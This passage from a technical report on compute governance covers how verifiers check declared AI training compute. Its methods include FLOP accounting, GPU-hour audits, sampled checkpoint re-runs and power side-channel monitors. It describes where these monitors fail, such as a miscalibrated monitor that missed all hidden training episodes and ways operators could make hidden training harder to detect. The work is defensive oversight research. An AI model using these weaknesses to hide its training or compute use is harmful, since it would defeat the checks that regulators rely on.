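| Tile padding | 4.1×10^23 |
| Unexplained | 1.0×10^24 |
| Total | 1.50×10^25 |

The remaining 1.0×10^24 FLOP could have an innocent cause, such as several crashes that forced the cluster to repeat about 7% of its training steps. But if that compute belonged in the declared total, the total would be 1.10×10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold.

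A kernel timeline could confirm most of these rows. The amount of extra work also depends on the kind of recomputation. Operators can repeat only the attention products, which saves much of the memory for far less extra work than full recomputation. This adds about 2.6% to the operation count for a layer 16,384 wide and texts of 8,192 tokens, based on the formulas in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*. An operator who used only this method could not explain a 50% gap with recomputation.

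The verifier needs to compare the declared total with a range rather than a single number. Suppose the hardware count of 1.5×10^25 is accurate to within 5%, and the evidence supports a ratio of executed to model operations between 1.4 and 1.5. The run then performed between 0.95×10^25 and 1.13×10^25 model operations. This range is consistent with the declaration but does not show whether the run crossed the threshold.

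### Accounting for a whole cluster

In compute accounting, the verifier starts with the workloads an operator declares and checks whether they explain everything its chips did. If they cover nearly all of a cluster's use, too little compute is left for another large training run.

Baker and colleagues describe three versions of it. One uses GPU-hours:

GPU-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per GPU-hour × assumed MFU)

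The verifier calculates how much GPU time the declared operations should have taken, which reverses the hardware method in Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre.

Another version estimates the executed operations from physical measurements, such as power draw, and compares them with

executed operations accounted for = declared model operations × assumed ratio of executed to model operations

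In both versions, the verifier deliberately makes assumptions that account for less of the total, so that undeclared work is harder to miss. Suppose the 10,000 H100s spent 30 days on the run declared at 10^25 FLOP and executed 1.5×10^25. They used 7.2 million GPU-hours, and their MFU was 39%:

| What the verifier adds up | Assumption | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | MFU of 50% | 78% |
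| GPU-hours | MFU of 39% | 100% |
| Executed operations | No recomputation | 67% |
| Executed operations | Full forward pass repeated once | 89% |
| Executed operations | 1.5 executed per model operation | 100% |

At an assumed MFU of 50%, about 1.6 million GPU-hours are unexplained, enough for another 2.8×10^24 operations. The operator may simply have run its chips less efficiently than the verifier assumed. The 50% assumption would account for only 36% of the GPU-hours in a run at 18% utilization, the average that Beam's developers reported.

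Baker and colleagues suggest reducing such false alarms by estimating the best MFU the operator could realistically achieve and offering technical help to reach it. For the version based on executed operations, an agreement could limit how much operators recompute. Banning recomputation would make the comparison simple but training much less efficient. Text generation does not have this problem because it normally involves no recomputation.

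Power-based estimates of executed operations are also less certain than the formula suggests. The same power reading can match one operation count for training and another for inference, so the operator would have to show that it had produced the results of one of those workloads. The bound β from the previous section shows how wide the remaining range can be.

Their third version counts the GPU-hours in which power draw or network traffic is consistent with the declared work, so it depends on recognising workloads from outside the chip.

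### Re-running a sample

Compute accounting can be no more accurate than the declared operation counts, and even honest counts can be wrong by a factor of three when training software uses the wrong formula. A verifier can check a declared workload by rerunning parts of it. For training, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next and compares the results. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a separate cluster that both sides have secured, because the verifier needs the operator's code, data and model.

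A matching result is evidence that the declared steps took place, but it does not show how many operations the original chips executed. The verifier can calculate the number of model operations from the code or measure it with a profiler during the re-run.

A small sample can be enough to find large errors. If 10% of the segments between checkpoints are wrong, re-running 29 random segments gives a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But even a few segments can take a lot of compute to re-run. If the 10^25-operation run has 1,000 equal segments, re-running 29 takes 2.9×10^23 operations, or about eight and a half days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization. Saving ten times as many checkpoints would cut this compute to a tenth but require ten times the storage.

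Checking text generation takes less compute, because the verifier can re-run individual requests. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) considers re-running 50 random batches a day, a total of 3,200 texts averaging 6,000 tokens each. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its texts, the chance of finding at least one is 96%. The sample contains about 19 million tokens. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many AI models, reports handling roughly 100,000 times as many each day (2 trillion). Re-running the daily sample would take a computer sustaining 44 TFLOP/s, less than a twentieth of an H100's peak rate.

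With 500 batches a day, the chance of finding an error rate of 0.01% is also 96%. If those texts averaged 100,000 tokens, the verifier would need 7.4 PFLOP/s. That figure is probably too low, because the formula leaves out the products in attention that grow with text length.

The detection rates match the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of misreported texts and k is the number the verifier re-runs. The formula treats the texts as independent. If a logging fault affected every text in 0.1% of batches, sampling 50 batches would have only a 5% chance of finding it. The sample also comes from the operator's declared work, so it cannot include a job missing from the log.

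A workload can be re-run exactly only if its arithmetic is repeatable. Computers round after most floating-point operations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Baker and colleagues recommend recording the random seeds, keeping the same batches and, in the simplest case, using integer arithmetic, where the order of addition does not affect the result. For training, they report only limited tests of the methods for detecting false records.

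In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart gave rough estimates of how feasible these proposals were and how long each would take to develop:

| Proposal | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of how chips were used | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Recognising approved work from recorded signatures | High | Under 2 years |
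| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running parts of a workload | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof enclosures with a second processor | Medium | 2–5 years |

The short timeline for compute accounting may be optimistic, because Baker and colleagues' first two versions depend on predicting a workload's best MFU and power draw, which was still an open problem in July 2025.

### Recognising the kind of work

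Recognising a workload is a different task from counting its operations, and researchers have tested it more directly. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the extra power cables of an H200, a close relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. They recorded each model ten times in inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training.

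They then trained a classifier to label each recording as training, inference or non-AI work. It was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because the GPU's power drops briefly when it updates the model's weights, a step limited by memory speed.

The 97% accuracy was measured on a collection in which more than half of the recordings were of training, and it could be different in a data centre that mostly runs inference. The tests used only one GPU, so they do not show whether the classifier would work on another.

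In November 2026, Kimpson tested a monitor that learned the normal current of the declared work rather than what training looks like, also on one H200. The monitor raised an alarm when the signal looked different. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. All the AI workloads used one small model with 168 million parameters, and the recordings totalled 23.4 hours.

On the test day, Kimpson ran episodes of undeclared training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, during declared text generation. The monitor flagged all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full. Of these, 47 began while an earlier alarm was still active. For the others, the median delay before a new alarm was 3 seconds.

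The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for only 0.475, so the result is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur on a busy GPU. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 individually monitored GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

Results also depend on which recordings the verifier uses. In one test, the monitor learned only from text generation, but Kimpson set its alarm threshold using recordings of both text generation and idling. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes and raised no false alarms, so the verifier would have had no warning that the monitor had stopped working. Both studies found that an operator could make some hidden training harder to detect.

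Neither study gives a total number of operations. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier does not use the overall strength of the signal, which might have helped show how heavily the GPU was being used. Both studies used probes that record changes in current but not its steady level and so cannot measure average power. An hour of training at 20% utilization could get the same label as an hour at 50%, despite involving less than half as many operations.

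An alarm from Kimpson's monitor gives even less information about the operation count, because it means only that the current did not look like the declared work. It almost always flagged non-AI programs, and it also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so never changed the model.

Recognition could still help set an upper limit on training compute. Suppose a verifier identifies 70% of the GPU-hours on the 10,000 H100s as inference. The remaining 30% could contain at most 7.7×10^24 operations at the 16-bit peak rate. If 3% of the hours labelled as inference were really training, the limit would rise to 8.2×10^24, which is still below the EU threshold. With the same labelling error, the limit at the FP8 peak rate would be 1.6×10^25, which is above the threshold. None of these limits includes inference that generated private training data.
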